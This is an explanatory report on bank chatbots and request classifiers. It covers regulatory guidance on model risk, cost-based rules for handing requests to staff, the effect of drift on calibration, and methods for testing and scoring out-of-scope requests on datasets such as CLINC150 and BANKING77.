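The CFPB's 2023 report *Chatbots in consumer finance* used complaints and a market review to examine what happens when chatbots fail. All ten of the largest US commercial banks used chatbots at the time, and an estimated 37% of the US population had interacted with one in 2022. The CFPB warned that a chatbot may recognise a dispute only if the customer uses particular words, and may fail to detect that someone is invoking their rights under federal law. It also described "doom loops", in which customers keep getting unhelpful answers and can't reach a person. These often start when the chatbot can't handle the customer's problem.

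One person complained that they had received a debt collection notice from a company where they had no account, and the company's chat kept telling them to log in. A bank that trains its classifier only on messages from logged-in customers could easily make the same mistake, since people who aren't customers also write to banks, for example about a debt or a stolen identity. Another person tried to get help with a credit card payment on the day it was due, but the virtual assistant kept leading them back to where they started. Any bank would expect questions about card payments, so having an intent for a request doesn't guarantee that the customer gets help.

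The evidence on missed disputes is weaker. In the CFPB's example, agents on a chat service twice promised to open a customer's dispute, but it never appeared in online banking. The customer mentions three agents, who may well have been people and who seem to have understood the request but not acted on it. Complaints also can't show how often chatbots fail, because satisfied customers have no reason to complain. Many chatbots in 2023 still relied on keywords or fixed menus, so the report offers little evidence of how often a modern language model would miss a dispute.

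The report created no legal duties, as the CFPB stated in a note. The CFPB has since labelled the accompanying press release as archived and possibly outdated, but the report was still on its website in July 2026. The deadlines in Regulations E and Z don't depend on the report's status.

No court or ombudsman appears to have published a decision about a bank chatbot that misrouted a request. In the best-known chatbot ruling, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable because its chatbot had given a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A bank that blamed its classifier for a lost fraud report would probably fail too, although Air Canada's chatbot had given a wrong answer rather than misrouted a request.

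### When to hand a request to a person

A bank can use the costs of errors to decide which requests its software should handle. Let $H$ be the cost of a hand-over, meaning that a member of staff deals with the request. Let $L$ be the loss from a wrong automatic action, and $p$ the probability that the classifier has chosen the right intent. If a correct automatic action costs nothing, automatic handling costs $(1-p)L$ on average. Handing the request over is cheaper when

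$$H < (1-p)L, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p < 1 - \frac{H}{L}$$

The rule is an old one. The computer scientist C. K. Chow published a general version in 1970, long before chatbots became common.

Suppose a hand-over costs the invented bank £5 and a typical wrong action costs £20. The threshold is 1 − 5/20, or 0.75, so the bank should hand over any request for which the classifier has less than a 75% chance of being right. For a missed fraud report that costs £500, the threshold rises to 1 − 5/500, or 0.99. If the error costs £3, the threshold is negative, and handing the request over would never save the bank money.

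A single threshold for all intents doesn't account for these differences. The 0.85 threshold in the financial classifier, for example, implies that every error is about 6.7 times as bad as asking the customer to rephrase. That ratio may be reasonable for a question about fees, but it is far too low for fraud.

The simple rule has a flaw, however. The loss depends on what the customer actually wanted, and the bank doesn't know that when it has to decide. The classifier might be 97% sure that a message is a balance question, with a 2% chance that it is a fraud report and a 1% chance that it is something else. If the bank sets the threshold by the predicted intent, it will use 0.75 and answer the message automatically. To include the possible fraud report, it has to add up the losses over all intents:

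$$\text{expected loss} = \sum_{j} p_j \, L_{aj}$$

Here $p_j$ is the probability that the customer meant intent $j$, and $L_{aj}$ is the loss if the software acts on intent $a$ when the customer meant $j$. The expected loss for this message is 0.02 × £500 + 0.01 × £20 = £10.20. This is more than the £5 cost of a hand-over, so a person should read the message even though it is almost certainly about a balance.

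At these prices, the bank should hand staff any message with more than a 1% chance of being a fraud report, even if another intent is more likely. At exactly 1%, the bank breaks even, because staff would read 100 messages for £500 to find, on average, one report worth £500.

Staff also make mistakes. If they misread a share $e$ of requests, and their mistakes cost as much as the software's, a hand-over costs $H + eL$ and the threshold becomes $1 - e - H/L$. If staff misread 2% of requests, the threshold for a £500 error falls from 0.99 to 0.97. $H$ also rises when phone lines are as busy as they were in the spring of 2020, because a hand-over can then mean a long wait, which is dangerous for someone whose account is being emptied.

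The result also depends on what the bank includes in $L$. A bank that counted only its own refunds and staff time would set the loss from an ignored hardship notice close to zero, even though the borrower could default. Legal duties also limit what the bank can decide on cost alone. Regulation E makes no exception for disputes that were too expensive to find, so a bank might sensibly send every likely dispute to staff, even where the formula favours automatic handling.

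Even rough estimates help a bank decide what to fix first. If 1% of the invented bank's 16,340 weekly errors were missed fraud reports costing £500 each, and the rest cost £20 each, the total loss would be about £405,000 a week. The 163 missed fraud reports would account for a fifth of it.

### How drift undermines the hand-over rule

The rule depends on the true probability that the classifier is right, but the bank has only the classifier's confidence score. The two agree if the classifier is well calibrated, meaning that about 80% of its answers with a score of 0.80 are correct. A bank can check this on labelled messages before launch and adjust the scores if necessary, but the check is valid only for messages like those it used.

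Suppose 1,000 requests a week at the invented bank get a score of about 0.80, and 800 of them are classified correctly. The threshold for an ordinary error is 0.75, so the software handles them all. The 200 errors cost £4,000, while handing over all 1,000 would have cost £5,000.

Then the new product arrives, and 600 of the additional out-of-scope messages also get a score of about 0.80. All 600 are wrong, because no intent fits them. The software now handles 1,600 requests a week in this group and gets half of them right. The 800 errors cost £16,000, twice as much as handing over all 1,600 requests. The scores are still about 0.80, so under the rule the software still handles these requests automatically.

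High thresholds are even more fragile. Suppose the classifier gets 995 of 1,000 messages right, which justifies a 0.99 threshold. If ten out-of-scope messages with equally high scores also arrive, accuracy falls to 995/1,010, or 98.5%, and automatic handling is no longer worth the risk. Such high accuracy is also hard to verify. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, the bank would have to check about 300 messages and find no errors.

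Summing the losses over all intents still leaves out requests outside the list, however dangerous they are, because the softmax gives them no probability. Raising the threshold may not help much either. In the earlier example about buying gold, if the savings account had scored 9 instead of 6, its percentage would have been 99.4%, enough to pass even the fraud threshold.

Calibration can also fail when every request is in scope. Suppose a message has a 0.5% chance of being a fraud report and the expected loss from ignoring that possibility is £2.50. During a wave of scams, fraud reports become four times as common relative to other requests. If customers word their requests as before, the chance for this message rises to about 2% and the expected loss to about £10. The classifier was trained on the old mix of intents, so it still outputs 0.5%, and the software handles a message that should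 now go to staff.

Staff are least likely to read the messages that the software handles automatically. A bank that checks only the messages passed to staff won't discover that the software's confident answers have become worse, so it also has to check a random sample of the automatically handled messages.

### The US guidance on models

Consumer law covers what the bank owes its customers, and guidance from the three federal banking regulators covers how it should manage its models. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced their 2011 guidance, known as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's version is *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2. The OCC, which supervises national banks, issued the same guidance with a bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026).

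The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, although it may also matter to a smaller bank with many or unusually complex models. It isn't binding, and the agencies say examiners will not criticise a bank merely for not following it. The agencies can still act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or violations of law, such as a missed Regulation E deadline.

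The agencies' description of ongoing monitoring fits a request classifier well: evaluating whether a model performs as expected given possible changes in "products, exposures, activities, clients, data relevance, or market conditions". A pay-later card is a change in products, and customers who mix languages are a change in clients. If a model no longer performs as expected, the bank may need to adjust it, redevelop it, or add an overlay (a correction applied to the model's output). The agencies also mention recalibration, which the invented bank would need when labels scored 0.80 are no longer right 80% of the time.

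The guidance sets no minimum accuracy, sample size or timetable. How often a bank should check a model depends partly on its materiality, which combines the model's purpose with how much the bank's decisions depend on it. The agencies generally consider models that help a bank meet regulatory requirements to be riskier than others. If a classifier determines whether a payment dispute reaches the people who must investigate it, the bank therefore has good reason to treat it as material. A bank that considered the classifier immaterial because it only sorts messages might do little more than list it and watch for changes.

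Monitoring also involves comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes. A bank can check a credit model by waiting to see who repays, but to check a request classifier, someone has to find out what the customer wanted. The same principles apply to software bought from a supplier, even if the supplier keeps its code and training data secret. A bank that, like İşbank, uses an assistant from an outside company would therefore still need its own evidence that the assistant interprets customers' requests correctly.

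### Whether the type of model changes the rules

The agencies left generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) out of the April guidance because they considered the technology new and rapidly evolving. Oddly, it seems a bank could therefore move its classifier outside the guidance by replacing an encoder with a prompted model that does the same job.

The text mostly supports this reading. The guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into "quantitative estimates". An encoder classifier outputs a label, but it chooses that label from percentages, which are quantitative estimates. According to a footnote, the principles also apply to AI models that are neither generative nor agentic. An encoder classifier therefore almost certainly falls within the guidance, while a prompted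 model is generative and falls outside it. A simple keyword list would also fall outside it, because the definition excludes software that follows fixed rules without an underlying theory.

It is less clear whether the guidance covers other designs, because the footnote doesn't define generative AI. Ryt Bank's classifier is a generative model with extra training for sorting messages, so a similar system at a US bank would probably be excluded. If developers gave the same model a final layer that outputs only scores, it would no longer generate text, and a bank could argue either way. If a bank used an encoder for easy messages and a prompted model for difficult ones, the guidance would cover only the encoder.

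Despite the exclusion, a bank should still supervise a prompted model. In the same footnote, regulators tell banks to use their own risk management to decide on suitable controls. An American Banker opinion piece, *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, objected that this left bankers to sort out many questions about AI for themselves.

The OCC filled part of the gap for national banks on 4 November 2026 with a framework for its examiners. Following an executive order, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) uses that term for everything US law previously called artificial intelligence, not only for extremely capable systems. The framework covers customer service, among other uses. The OCC describes it as "more applicable" to generative and agentic systems and refers to the April guidance for other models. According to Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework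 For "Super Intelligence"* (2026), the OCC was the first federal bank regulator to publish a framework specifically for AI.

The two types of classifier therefore still come under different documents, but the OCC's main principle is to judge risk by the consequences of a failure, the system's autonomy and the degree of human oversight, rather than by technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) also lists reversibility and the effect on customers among the factors. By these standards, an encoder classifier and a prompted model deserve similar controls if they send the same fraud reports to the same teams.

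Still, a prompted model is worth checking more often, because its behaviour can change when someone edits its instructions or the supplier updates the model, even if customers write as before. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) reports that the OCC thinks a single validation may not be enough for such systems. A bank would have to repeat its tests after each of these changes, and its contract should require the supplier to announce model updates.

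The framework also covers what banks should do after an error. According to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), the OCC suggests that banks identify everyone affected, assess the harm to each person and independently verify that they have put things right. If the invented bank discovered in June that its classifier had been labelling disputes as balance questions since April, it would need the original messages, the labels and a record of what the software did. Without them, it couldn't find the affected customers who hadn't complained.

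Like the April guidance, the framework creates no enforceable requirements. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) notes that examiners may still refer to it when they evaluate a bank. State regulators supervise about 79% of US banks, and their umbrella organisation published questions and risk tiers for AI examinations in September 2026, as Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*. These could matter more than SR 26-2 to the many state-chartered banks with less than $30 billion in assets.

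The federal agencies also announced in April that they would "in the near future" ask the public for information about banks' use of AI. They don't appear to have done so by early December 2026. In June, CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* described the request as still only planned, as did CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) in July. The FDIC has published a request that mentions agentic AI, but it concerns the agency's technology examinations, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*.

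Request classifiers are probably not examiners' first concern. According to unnamed sources in a Reuters report carried by CNA, regulators have asked about higher-risk uses such as lending, identity checks and sanctions screening. By October, they were also asking about autonomous agents and cyberattacks, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). A bank therefore can't count on an examiner to find a badly drifting classifier before customers do.

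### The UK, the EU and Singapore

UK model risk rules, by contrast, treat encoder and prompted models alike. The Prudential Regulation Authority's statement on model risk, SS1/23, took effect in May 2024 and applies to banks that have permission to calculate capital requirements with their own models. It does not exclude generative AI, and its definition of a model expressly includes qualitative outputs, so a classifier that returns only a label such as "report fraud", without a percentage, can count. The Financial Conduct Authority's Consumer Duty also requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm to retail customers and to monitor the outcomes those customers get. If a bank knew its classifier was missing messages about hardship, it would struggle to argue that the resulting harm was unforeseeable.

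The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness but not sorting their messages, so an ordinary request classifier probably avoids the strictest requirements. If the classifier is part of a chatbot, the bank generally has to make sure customers know they are dealing with an AI system. Directive 2023/2673 on financial contracts made at a distance is more useful to a customer stuck in a loop with a chatbot. Member states had to apply it from June 2026, and it gives consumers a right to reach a person when a firm uses online tools such as chatbots to explain a contract. The right applies before they sign and, in justified cases, afterwards, though some products come under separate EU rules.

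The Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk in November 2025 that would apply to all financial institutions. The guidelines cover generative AI and AI agents as well as older kinds of model. Institutions would be expected to assess each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and how much they rely on it. A bank couldn't avoid the guidelines by switching to another type of classifier, although a small bank with a simple one could use lighter controls.

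## Testing the classifier on requests it was not built for

Regulators expect banks to check that their models keep working, but leave the choice of test to the banks. The most common test is a random split, in which developers shuffle the labelled messages, train the classifier on most of them and test it on the rest. This shows how well the classifier handles more messages from the same months, but not how well it will handle next year's messages or requests that fit none of its intents.

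### Why a random split overstates later accuracy

A random split spreads every topic, outage and product name over both the training and test data. If card payments failed one morning in March, some of that morning's messages go into training and others into the test, so the classifier can score well by remembering them. The same happens when a customer writes several times in nearly the same words. In *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019) built CLINC150 from queries written by crowd workers. They kept all of a worker's in-scope queries in one part of the data, because training and test queries would otherwise be "unrealistically similar".

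Lu, Reddy and de Vries (2023), in *The StatCan Dialogue Dataset*, used live chats from Statistics Canada's website to train models to find the data table a user was looking for. They drew the training and validation conversations at random from March 2019 to early September 2020, and took the test conversations from the following six months. The share of cases in which the right table was among a model's top suggestions was between 13% and 28.3% lower on the test set than on the validation set, depending on the model.

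About 37% of the tables in the later conversations had never appeared in training, compared with 12% of those in the validation set. Users had also become more interested in business, health and information technology, and less in pensions and income. A bank with 50 intents would probably see a smaller drop in performance, since these models had to choose among far more tables and the test period fell in the pandemic. But a bank that relied on a random split to test its classifier wouldn't detect the drop.

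### Splitting by date

A better test is to train the classifier on older messages and test it on the newest ones. Fu, Ni and Madahian (2026) did this in *FinDialogLens*, which describes a JPMorgan Chase system that searches traders' chatrooms for price requests that didn't lead to a trade. They labelled 47,362 messages from 2023 and 2024 and reserved those from June and July 2024, the latest period in their data, for the test. They split the data by date because the system in use also learns from past conversations and is then applied to new ones.

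On the 966 price requests in those two months, the best version got 92.1% of the final prices and 94.3% of the trade outcomes right. These figures are more believable than results from a random split would be, but the researchers didn't run one, so it's unknown how much higher those scores would have been. Professional traders also write very differently from a bank's retail customers.

If the invented bank has a year of labelled messages, it could train the classifier on January to August, choose its thresholds on September and October, and test it on November and December. It must not adjust anything after seeing the test results, or the November and December messages no longer count as new. After the test, but before launch, it can retrain the classifier on the whole year, because the latest messages are probably the most useful. All the labels should follow the list of intents the bank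 will use at launch.

A single split by date can also happen to test a classifier on an unusual month. The study of StockTwits posts avoided this by moving the dividing date forward a month at a time, which gave 35 results instead of one. Even so, a split by date tests only changes that have already happened. If the bank launched no products during the year, the test doesn't measure how well the classifier works when the bank launches one.

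### Holding out whole intents

A bank can simulate a new kind of request by removing some intents from the classifier and treating their messages as out of scope. The invented bank could train on 40 of its 50 intents and count how many messages from the other ten the system flags. This is a fair test because whether a request is in scope depends on the list of intents, as Atuhurra, Kamigaito and colleagues (2024) point out in *Domain Adaptation in Intent Classification Systems*. It also takes little extra work, because staff have already labelled the messages.

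The result depends heavily on which intents the bank removes. If it removes "report a lost card" but keeps "order a replacement card", the classifier can easily mistake one for the other. If it removes an intent unlike the others, the messages are easier to flag as outside the list. The bank could run the test five times, removing ten different intents each time so that every intent is left out once, and look at the worst results as well as the average. It would then know, for example, whether the system would flag a type of fraud for which it had no intent.

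The bank has to remove the chosen messages from everything it uses to build the system, including the data for choosing thresholds. With a prompted model, the bank can only delete the intents from the instructions, because the model was already trained on text about topics such as lost cards.

Larson and colleagues object more fundamentally that the held-out intents in such tests form a few tidy groups, while customers who don't know what a system can do ask for all sorts of things. A classifier might recognise that 200 messages about one missing topic don't fit any of its categories and still fail on 200 messages about 200 different missing topics.

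### Collecting messages that staff could not place

The bank needs real messages to get that variety. Two staff members can independently label a random sample of incoming requests, and the bank can keep the ones that neither can match to a suitable intent. Messages from the hand-over queue alone are not enough, because they leave out requests that the system confidently misrouted.

The drawback is that when 2% of requests are out of scope, staff have to label 5,000 messages to find about 100 of them. If the system flags 80 of those 100, its true detection rate could still be about eight percentage points above or below 80%. Halving that margin would take four times as many messages, or 20,000.

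Invented requests still need to be checked. When Larson and colleagues gave crowd workers prompts meant to produce out-of-scope queries, only about 69% of the results were out of scope. The rest matched one of the 150 intents, and people who knew the list of intents well had to check every query.

Staff may also be unable to place a message for reasons other than a missing intent. *Multi-View Zero-Shot Open Intent Induction from Dialogues* (2023) examines banking dialogues in which 63% of the utterances belonged to none of the listed intents, mostly because they were everyday conversation. "I need to make a deposit like now" was hard to interpret without the rest of the conversation. Another customer wanted to close a savings account and move the balance, which fits two intents. Staff therefore need separate labels for small talk, missing context and multiple intents. If they label all of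 these "out of scope", the test will measure several problems at once.

Researchers often drop the difficult cases instead. Fu and colleagues excluded cases on which their two annotators disagreed (less than 1% of the data) and price requests whose outcome wasn't clear from the chat (about 1% of price requests). That is reasonable for a system that extracts prices. But only 2% of the invented bank's requests are out of scope at launch, so similar exclusions could remove most of the requests the test is meant to find.

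### Recall, false alarms and precision

To score any of these tests, the bank counts how many out-of-scope and in-scope requests the system flags:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{out-of-scope requests flagged}}{\text{all out-of-scope requests}}$$

$$\text{false-alarm rate} = \frac{\text{in-scope requests flagged}}{\text{all in-scope requests}}$$

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{out-of-scope requests flagged}}{\text{all requests flagged}}$$

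Recall means little without the false-alarm rate, because a system that flags every message has a recall of 100%. Precision tells staff how many of the flagged messages they read will really be out of scope. Unlike the other two measures, it also depends on how common out-of-scope requests are. If their share is $u$, the recall is $R$ and the false-alarm rate is $F$, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{uR}{uR + (1-u)F}$$

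Suppose the invented bank's system has a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. These are its results for 100,000 requests a week:

| | At launch (2% out of scope) | After the new product (6%) |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope requests | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| Flagged correctly | 1,600 | 4,800 |
| Missed | 400 | 1,200 |
| In-scope requests flagged by mistake | 4,900 | 4,700 |
| Precision | About 25% | About 51% |

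At launch, the system wrongly flags only one in-scope request in 20, but in-scope requests outnumber out-of-scope ones 49 to 1, so three out of four flagged messages are false alarms. To reach 50% precision with the same recall, the bank would have to reduce the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 1.6%.

After the new product arrives, precision doubles although the system is no better than before, and the number of missed requests triples. A manager who watched only precision would think the system was improving.

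Whether a precision of 25% is acceptable depends on the costs in the hand-over rule. If each flagged message costs £5 of staff time and each out-of-scope request that staff catch avoids a £20 error, flagging pays for itself when precision is above 5/20, or 25%. At launch, the bank would spend £32,500 a week to avoid £32,000 of errors, almost breaking even. If 6% of messages were out of scope, it would spend £47,500 to avoid £96,000. The benefit is somewhat larger than these figures in both cases, because the classifier would have misrouted some of the in-scope messages that were flagged by mistake.

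Researchers also use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen out-of-scope request gets a higher unfamiliarity score than a randomly chosen in-scope one. A perfect system has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. AUROC is useful for comparing scoring methods because it requires no threshold and doesn't depend on the share of out-of-scope requests.

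Two systems with the same AUROC can catch very different shares of out-of-scope requests at the false-alarm rate a bank can tolerate. Suppose system A scores 70% of out-of-scope requests above every in-scope request and scatters the other 30% evenly among the in-scope ones. System B scores 70% of in-scope requests below every out-of-scope request and scatters the other 30% evenly among the out-of-scope ones. Both have an AUROC of 0.85. If the bank can tolerate wrongly flagging 5% of in-scope requests, system A catches about 72% of out-of-scope requests and system B about 17%.

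### CLINC150 and BANKING77

Banks rarely publish customers' messages, so most research relies on a few public collections. CLINC150 has 22,500 in-scope queries, spread evenly over 150 intents, and 1,200 out-of-scope queries, such as "how are my sports teams doing". Its test set contains 4,500 of the in-scope queries and 1,000 of the out-of-scope ones.

In 2019, Rasa, a platform for building chatbots, had the best recall on the out-of-scope queries, at 66%. It was trained on 250 out-of-scope examples and got 90.9% of in-scope queries right. BERT got 96.7% of in-scope queries right, but its out-of-scope recall with the same training data was 59.2%. When BERT used a confidence threshold instead of out-of-scope examples, its recall was 52.3%.

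Larson and colleagues left out precision because they considered false alarms less serious, reasoning that a customer who gets one can try again. False alarms matter more to a bank that sends every flagged message to staff, because staff must handle each one.

BANKING77 is closer to a real bank's problem, but it has no out-of-scope messages. Casanueva, Temčinas and colleagues released it in *Efficient Intent Detection with Dual Sentence Encoders* (2020), with 13,083 customer messages sorted into 77 intents, some of which overlap. For example, a classifier has to distinguish a top-up that failed from one that went through and was then reversed. BERT's accuracy was 93.7% when they trained it on all the training messages and 83.4% when they used only ten per intent.

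A single word can mislead a classifier when the intents are very similar. *Visual Analytics for Fine-grained Text Classification Models and Datasets* (2024) traces three errors on BANKING77 to the word "card", which led the model to classify requests for a spare card as questions about the fee for topping up by card.

*RuleChef* (2026) reports that a prompted model, Kimi-K2-Instruct, correctly classified over 98% of 200 BANKING77 messages from 25 intents. Every message had a correct intent, so the test didn't measure how the model would handle a message without one.

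### Errors in BANKING77's labels

Some of BANKING77's labels also appear to be wrong. Ying and Thomas (2022), in *Label Errors in BANKING77*, became suspicious when their classifier did unexpectedly badly on several intents. They searched the 10,003 training messages in two ways. Using a method called confident learning, they trained a classifier on part of the data, predicted the labels of the rest, and found 965 suspicious messages whose labels conflicted with the predictions. They also looked for pairs of messages with very similar embeddings but different labels, which produced 590 suspicious messages. Because 127 messages were on both lists, the total was 1,428, or 14% of the training messages.

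Some of the labels are plainly wrong. "How many days processing new card?" has the label for contactless payments that don't work, and a question about the status of a new card has the label for lost or stolen cards. But Ying and Thomas didn't check all 1,428 messages by hand, and the two methods proposed the same correction for only 80 of the 127 messages they both flagged. In many of the other cases, two labels may be equally defensible. The true error rate could therefore be well below 14%.

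When Ying and Thomas removed all the suspicious messages, their classifier's accuracy rose from 88.2% to 92.4%. This doesn't prove that it learned more from cleaner data, because they also removed the messages from the test portions, which made the test easier. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (2024) mentions the criticism but keeps the original labels so that its results can be compared with earlier ones. That is sensible for research, but a difference of one or two points between classifiers on BANKING77 may then reflect little more than how well they reproduce doubtful labels.

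A bank can run the same kind of check on its own data. Cleanlab's *Text Classification with Noisy Labels*, a tutorial for a free software tool, demonstrates it on 1,000 messages from an online bank's customers. A person still has to read the messages the tool picks out, because the classifier's prediction may be wrong rather than the label.

### Near and far requests in BANKING77-OOS

In *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?*, Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2021) created BANKING77-OOS by holding out 27 of BANKING77's 77 intents, including compromised cards, lost or stolen cards, forgotten passcodes and cards swallowed by a cash machine. Messages about the held-out intents became the near out-of-scope requests, and the other 50 intents remained in scope.

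The researchers took their far out-of-scope requests from CLINC150. They had checked 100 of its out-of-scope requests and found that only four related to banking and none to credit cards. Good results on these requests are therefore weak evidence that a bank's classifier can handle near out-of-scope requests.

Zhang and colleagues trained five models of the BERT family with five or ten examples per intent and no out-of-scope examples. The system flagged a message if the model's highest percentage was below a threshold. They chose the threshold that gave the highest sum of in-scope accuracy and out-of-scope recall on a separate set of messages, and did this separately for near and far requests. These are the results for RoBERTa, generally the best of the five, with ten examples per intent. The false-alarm rates are approximate and follow from the other figures and the size of the test:

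| | Near out-of-scope | Far out-of-scope |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 79.1% | 94.0% |
| Precision | 55.8% | 73.3% |
| In-scope requests classified correctly | 59.7% | 70.3% |
| False-alarm rate | About 34% | About 17% |

The system achieved its recall of 79.1% by flagging about a third of the requests it should have handled. BERT with only five examples per intent had a higher recall on near requests, 90.9%, but it classified only 25.4% of in-scope requests correctly, which is too few for a bank to use it.

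The precision of 55.8% is also much higher than a bank could expect, because near out-of-scope requests made up 35% of the messages in that test. With the same recall and false-alarm rate, precision at the invented bank would be about 5% at launch and 13% after the new product is introduced. At launch, staff would have to read nearly 35,000 flagged messages a week to find fewer than 1,600 out-of-scope ones.

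These results are now mainly of historical interest. RoBERTa dates from 2019, and ten examples per intent is very little, although Sali and Toraman's banking application had no more. Near requests were also harder than far ones in the researchers' other test, which used only ten in-scope banking intents from CLINC150. RoBERTa's precision in that test was 72.7% on near requests and 95.4% on far ones.

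Near requests are harder to detect than far ones. Zhang and colleagues found that far requests tended to get lower confidence scores than in-scope requests, while the scores of near requests were close to those of in-scope requests or mixed with them. A threshold works well only if most in-scope requests score above it and most out-of-scope requests score below it, so wherever the bank sets the threshold, it will either miss many near requests or flag many in-scope ones.

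In BANKING77, the message "Could you assist me in finding my lost card?" belongs to one of the held-out intents. "I found my lost card. Am I still able to use it?" belongs to an intent that stayed in scope, for linking an existing card to the app. A classifier that has learned to associate "lost card" with card linking could easily assign the first message to that intent with high confidence.

Shared words are only part of the explanation. Zhang and colleagues took pairs of intents that RoBERTa often confused and hid the five words each pair shared most often, but the model still misclassified most of the messages. Hiding the words left little except "what day" and "my water" in a message about when to pay a water bill, yet the model assigned it to an intent about the bill's balance with a score of 0.84. More training data didn't remove the problem either, as the scores of near out-of-scope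 requests rose when the researchers used all the available examples instead of five per intent.

In-scope requests can also get low scores, which makes the overlap worse. *TRACER*, which lets a cheap classifier handle only the messages on which it is likely to agree with a large language model, reports scores for two BANKING77 messages with the same intent. A message from a customer who had returned an item but didn't see it on the account scored 0.95, while "Why hasn't my return cleared my account?" scored 0.00.

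Some of the difficulty may come from the test itself. Atuhurra and colleagues describe the 27 held-out intents as semantically similar to the rest, but Zhang and colleagues report choosing them at random. Random selection can separate two intents that mean almost the same thing, such as "card delivery estimate", which was held out, and "card arrival", which was not. Ying and Thomas cite a question from each, and both customers want to know how long a new card takes to come. If a classifier assigns the "card delivery estimate" question to "card arrival", this counts as a miss, but the customer would probably get a useful answer. A bank that holds out intents should read a sample of such misses before concluding that its system is unsafe.

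### A near-perfect score on far requests

Test scores can also overstate how well a classifier works, as in a Brazilian test of a router for bank messages. *Text Message Routing System for Chat-Based Applications*, by De Angelo, Zanetti and colleagues, describes a system that sorts messages into relevant questions, unrelated questions, small talk and spam, and passes only the relevant questions to the bank's main chatbot. The best model, which adds a trained layer to an embedding model, classified 98.96% of 676 test messages correctly, including every unrelated question.

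The relevant questions came from a bank's help pages. The unrelated ones came from a Portuguese translation of SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia articles, such as which plateau the left part of Warsaw is on. These questions are as far from banking as the one about boiling lentils, so the perfect score shows only that the model can recognise far out-of-scope requests.

The test couldn't have revealed a problem with near requests, because the router counts any question related to banking as relevant. If a customer asks "Can I buy gold through the app?" and the bank doesn't offer gold, "relevant" is still the correct label, and the message goes to a chatbot that may have no answer. De Angelo and colleagues argue that the router effectively prevents the chatbot from inventing answers to out-of-scope questions. Their results support this for questions about Warsaw, but not for questions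 about products the bank doesn't sell.

The way the researchers collected the messages probably made the test even easier. Each category came from a different source, so the model could learn to recognise the style of an encyclopedia question or a translated spam message without understanding what the customer wanted. A language model also wrote two new versions of each original spam message, keeping its structure. If one version was in the training data and another in the test, the model was tested on a message very similar to one it had trained on. Each category also made up about a quarter of the messages, which is unlikely to match a real bank's traffic.

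De Angelo and colleagues acknowledge that the accuracy may not hold in all real situations and that ambiguous messages could cause problems. They also warn that the router might misclassify a badly written fraud report as spam and ignore it. The bank could run a harder test with few new materials by removing everything about loans from the chatbot's documents and the router's training data, then counting how many loan questions the router still passes to the chatbot.

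## Flagging a single unfamiliar request from the classifier's own scores

A bank can catch requests outside its list of intents with its existing classifier, without a separate router. For every message, the classifier already produces an embedding and one raw score per intent (a logit). Developers can turn either the embedding or the logits into a single number for how unfamiliar the message is, and the system flags any message whose number passes a threshold. They can usually do this without retraining the model and without any examples of out-of-scope requests.

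### The highest softmax probability

The simplest score is the highest of the percentages that the classifier computes anyway:

$$s(x) = \max_i p_i$$

The system flags a message if $s(x)$ is below the threshold. This score requires no extra computation. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed it in 2017, and *SABRE* (2026), which describes a tool for choosing among such scores, calls it the earliest and still the most cited.

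This method's best-known weakness is overconfidence, as when the customer asks about buying gold and the classifier gives 89% to "open a savings account". The method also raises false alarms when two intents overlap. *Distinguish Sense from Nonsense* (Qian, Qi and colleagues, 2022), which describes IBM's assistant platform, gives the example of a customer who wants to talk to an agent about a retirement account. If the assistant has one intent for agents and another for retirement accounts, each may get about 50%, and the system would flag the request even though it fits both intents.

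Other scores, such as the entropy $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, use all the percentages. If the top intent has 50%, the entropy is 0.69 when one other intent has the rest and 2.64 when the remaining 49 intents share it equally. Entropy therefore distinguishes uncertainty between two intents from uncertainty spread across many.

Yilmaz and Toraman (2022) tested this idea in *D2U*, which measures how far the classifier's probabilities are from an even spread over all intents. They trained BERT on BANKING77 and used out-of-scope messages from CLINC150. When set to catch 90% of those messages, a detector using the highest probability wrongly flagged 13.3% of in-scope requests, compared with 7.9% using entropy and 6.1% using the best of eight distance measures. The gain is worthwhile for a one-line change, but nearly all of these out-of-scope messages were unrelated to banking.

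### Energy

All these scores start from percentages, which depend only on the differences between the logits. The energy score, which Weitang Liu and colleagues introduced in 2020, also uses their overall level:

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_{j=1}^{C} e^{z_j}$$

A familiar message should have large logits and therefore a very negative energy. Suppose a classifier has only three intents: lost cards, savings accounts and branches. "I've lost my card" gets the logits (6, 2, 1), and "I lost at cards last night" gets (3, −1, −2):

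| | "I've lost my card" | "I lost at cards last night" |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | 6, 2, 1 | 3, −1, −2 |
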